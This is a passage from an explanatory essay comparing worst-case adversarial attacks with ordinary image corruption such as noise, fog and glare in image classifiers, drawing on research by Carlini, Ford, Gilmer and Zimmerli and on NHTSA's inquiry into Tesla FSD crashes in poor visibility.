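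Carlini and colleagues think some attacks are implausible. Researchers often mention altering road signs to fool self-driving cars, but few people would make money by doing this.

Their second reason applies even if there are no attackers. Suppose a system fails at random once in a billion times. The chance that a million random tests reveal the problem is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%.

A system that fails on one picture in a billion would almost certainly pass random testing, but a fleet of cars that processed a billion pictures a day would encounter the failure about once a day. A deliberate search for the worst input is much more likely to find it. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a capable attacker can't make the system fail, chance is unlikely to do so either.

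The third reason is scientific. Networks that beat people on clean photographs can fall to chance accuracy or below after changes that people barely notice. Average accuracy does not show this difference between people and networks.

However, worst-case tests are hard to do well. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are enough to estimate an average, but finding the worst input requires a search. If the search fails, the classifier may be robust, or the search may have been poor. Carlini and colleagues write that other researchers quickly showed that most published defenses were ineffective, usually by adapting their attacks to each defense.

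They also concede that limiting attackers to tiny changes is very restrictive and doesn't match real threats well, but argue that a classifier that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail when the attacker has more freedom. This is compatible with Gilmer and colleagues' criticism, because failing the standard test is good evidence that a system is insecure even though passing it doesn't show that the system is secure.

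### Noise and attacks as two views of the same errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that researchers who work on random noise and those who work on worst-case perturbations are studying the same thing. Every possible image can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate for each pixel value. The images that a classifier gets wrong form a region called the error set. Accuracy under noise depends on what fraction of a photograph's noisy copies fall inside the error set, while worst-case robustness depends on the distance from the photograph to the nearest point in the set.

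For a linear classifier, each of these quantities determines the other. Such a classifier computes the score w · x + b for an image x and chooses one label if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Take an image x₀ whose correct score is positive. The boundary between the labels is flat, and its distance from x₀ is

d = (w · x₀ + b) / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Now add Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The score changes by w · η, which follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The label becomes wrong when this change is below −(w · x₀ + b), which equals −d‖w‖. Dividing by σ‖w‖ gives the error rate

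μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose σ is 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

The noisy copies are much further away, typically at a distance of σ√n from the original, where n is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so for σ = 0.1 this distance is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. A 1% error rate at that distance therefore implies an error 24 times closer to the original. With only three pixel values, the noise would typically have a length of 0.17 and would usually be too short to reach the nearest error.

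A distance of 0.23 spread evenly over the picture changes each value by about one grey level, which nobody would see. The noise changes each value by about 25 grey levels. The difference is so large because the attacker puts the whole change along w, while only the part of the noise along w affects the score. That part has a typical size of σ however many pixels there are.

The same formula shows how slowly the nearest error recedes as a classifier gets better at handling noise.

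| Error rate in noise of σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise is further away by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a billion moves the nearest error only 2.6 times further away. This also supports Carlini and colleagues' point about random tests, since even a classifier that never failed in a million noisy trials could have an error so close to the original image that a person would hardly notice the difference.

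### How closely real networks follow the formula

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula still works for them. They used five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet: two with ordinary training, two with Gaussian noise training and one with adversarial training. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest misclassified image with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's error. According to the formula, the nearest misclassified image should be 2.33σ from the original.

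Most of the results were close to this line. Ford and colleagues conclude that a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain why tiny changes can fool a network, because a network that makes this many mistakes in noise should have errors about that close.

The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, with its nearest error farther away than predicted. Training on noise mainly increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate, while adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error.

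Each plotted point is a median over 50 images, so the agreement is rougher for single pictures. With noise of σ = 0.08 added to one ImageNet photograph, a network labelled it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.25, and the search found one at 0.19. But a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, the network would misclassify about 38% of the noisy copies. Either it misclassified far more of them than the 0.1% it labelled "miniature poodle", or the boundary near this photograph is not flat.

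The formula also applies to one image at a time, so an average error rate isn't enough. If a network failed on every noisy copy of 1% of the images and on no copy of the others, the average would be 1%, but most images could be far from any error. Ford and colleagues found errors to be more widespread, with about 40% of test images having an error rate of at least 0.1% for a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested on noise of σ = 0.1.

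Because of this link, researchers can use a simple noise test to spot defenses that may not work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defenses that other researchers had already defeated, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The defenses had only made it harder for the usual search methods to find errors.

### A limit that holds for every classifier

The experiments cover five networks, but part of the argument holds for any classifier. Take all the noisy copies of one image, and suppose that a share μ of them, less than half, are errors. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

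−σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

This is the same expression as before, and a flat boundary reaches the limit exactly. Any other shape does the same or worse. For instance, if the errors were scattered in small pockets, more of the noisy copies would have an error nearby.

If a network gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network's design. To raise the median distance to 0.5, the error rate would have to fall to about 3 in 10 million. Current training falls far short of that. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

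All five networks were already close to the limit, so they could become only slightly more robust to worst-case perturbations of noisy images unless they made fewer errors in noise.

The theorem doesn't cover clean photographs, though, which attackers usually start from. For clean images, the link between noise and attacks has been observed but not proved, and Ford and colleagues found an exception. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small changes but handled noise worse than an ordinary network. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78%, compared with 97% for the ordinary network. When random pixels were turned black, its accuracy was 28%, compared with 81%.

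That network seems to have learned to turn every pixel fully black or fully white, which cancels any small change. This works for images of ink on paper but makes the decision boundary far from flat. A network can therefore pass a worst-case test by exploiting the test's rules.

### Fog, contrast and a change of file format

The link also fails for fog and contrast loss, which disturb the low frequencies that adversarial training and noise training make a network rely on. The table shows Ford and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C, where random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

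| Training | All corruptions | Mildest fog | Heaviest fog | Mildest contrast loss | Heaviest contrast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 94.9% | 76.6% | 94.7% | 85.7% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 86.8% | 44.2% | 86.7% | 55.3% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.5% | 38.0% | 90.5% | 19.4% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 78.9% | 24.0% | 76.5% | 18.0% |

Adversarial training raised the average by almost five percentage points, which supports the idea that the two kinds of robustness are related. But anyone choosing a network for foggy roads by worst-case score would have picked one that lost 32 points in the heaviest fog.

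This seriously weakens Carlini and colleagues' second argument, that a system which withstands an attacker will also withstand random changes. The argument holds only for changes no larger than the attacker is allowed to make, and fog makes much larger ones. If the pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture typically differ from grey by 60 levels, halving the contrast moves the picture a distance of about 6.5. Ford and colleagues searched for errors only up to a distance of 1.

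Ford and colleagues also found a case where JPEG compression did about as much damage as an attack. They had trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise, and it labelled 57% of pictures correctly when their program added ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise directly. It scored only 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, which have the same corruption but were saved as JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Nobody had designed the compression to fool this network, so subtle changes that defeat a network can evidently occur by accident, at least when the network has adapted to one exact kind of noise.

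### Does more training data help?

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled images that a model gets wrong after the images are changed.

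They fitted the rate, in per cent, with

55.5 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images).

Ten times as much data lowers the rate by about three percentage points. Over the whole range of training sets, the fitted rate falls from 36% to 23%. Part of that improvement may come from model size, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in model size went with a reduction of 13 points.

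The quality of the data seems to matter more than the amount. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, 10.3%. The best SigLIP models almost matched it, but they had trained on about 155 times as many images.

Despite the paper's title, these results are mostly about corruption. Zimmerli and colleagues used random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, pasted objects, artistic renderings and ImageNet-C, none of which they computed for a particular model. In a small test of the geometric patterns, six people got more than 93% right at every strength, while several models did much worse.

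Zimmerli and colleagues summarise earlier research on worst-case attacks. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks improve with size and with large amounts of synthetic training data, but their accuracy under attack levels off at about 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures fool people too. Larger models also tend to withstand such attacks better on ImageNet. More data and larger models therefore help with both random noise and worst-case attacks, but haven't solved either problem.

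### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

An inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) offers evidence of harm from poor visibility. FSD is a driver assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and relies entirely on cameras. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

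NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the count had risen to nine crashes by March 2026, with one death and one reported injury. FSD includes software that should notice when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. In several, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

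Tesla has since changed the software, and its own analysis suggests the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA therefore upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which Chakraborty (2026) describes in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* as a required step before a possible recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

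In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. It asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, compared with clear conditions. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The inquiry still appeared to be open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

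These crashes fit Dodge and Karam's view that ordinary damage is the more pressing problem. They also show a gap in the benchmarks, since ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions include neither glare nor dust. But they don't show how dangerous poor visibility is for FSD, because nobody has published how many miles these cars drive in fog or glare. The alleged defect also involves more than recognition errors. NHTSA is asking whether the system detected that its view was poor and warned the driver in time, which a test of average accuracy doesn't measure.

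There seems to be no comparable public evidence of accidents caused by computed pixel changes. Differences in reporting may partly explain this. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a report to the regulator, whereas someone who has got a picture past a filter has good reason to keep quiet.

### Comparing the expected harm

One way to compare the two problems is to estimate the harm each causes:

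harm = number of affected images × failure rate × cost of one failure.

Suppose a marketplace website checks a million photographs a day for banned goods. Of these, 5% are blurred or noisy, and the classifier gets 20% of those wrong. Each mistake costs $1 of staff time, so blur and noise cost 50,000 × 0.2 × $1 = $10,000 a day. One photograph a day comes from an attacker, who succeeds 90% of the time and causes $1,000 of damage with each success. Attacks therefore cost $900 a day on average, less than a tenth of the cost of blur and noise.

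Changing a single assumption can reverse the answer.

| Assumption | Daily cost of corruption | Daily cost of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $10,000 | $900 |
| A successful attack costs $20,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| Attackers share their method and try 50 times a day | $10,000 | $45,000 |
| Better training cuts errors on corrupted images to 1% | $500 | $900 |

The number of attacks is the least certain of these figures because, unlike the frequency of fog, it depends on how often the classifier fails. Attackers come back when an attack works. The number of past attacks is therefore a poor guide to future attacks on any system that people can profit from fooling, such as a content filter or a detector of generated images.

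For a car, protecting against image corruption is usually more important than protecting against attacks. Hitting a pedestrian is equally bad whether the cause is low sun or an altered sign, so the priority depends on how often each problem occurs and how likely it is to cause a failure. Low sun affects many drivers on any clear morning, while few people have a motive to alter signs. An attack would have to be far more likely to succeed than glare is to cause a failure for the two to matter equally.

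Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did in Yin and colleagues' tests. On the invented website, losing one percentage point of accuracy on the 950,000 clean photographs would cost $9,500 a day, more than ten times the original harm from attacks. With 50 attacks a day, the training would be worth that cost if it prevented more than about a fifth of the attacks' harm.
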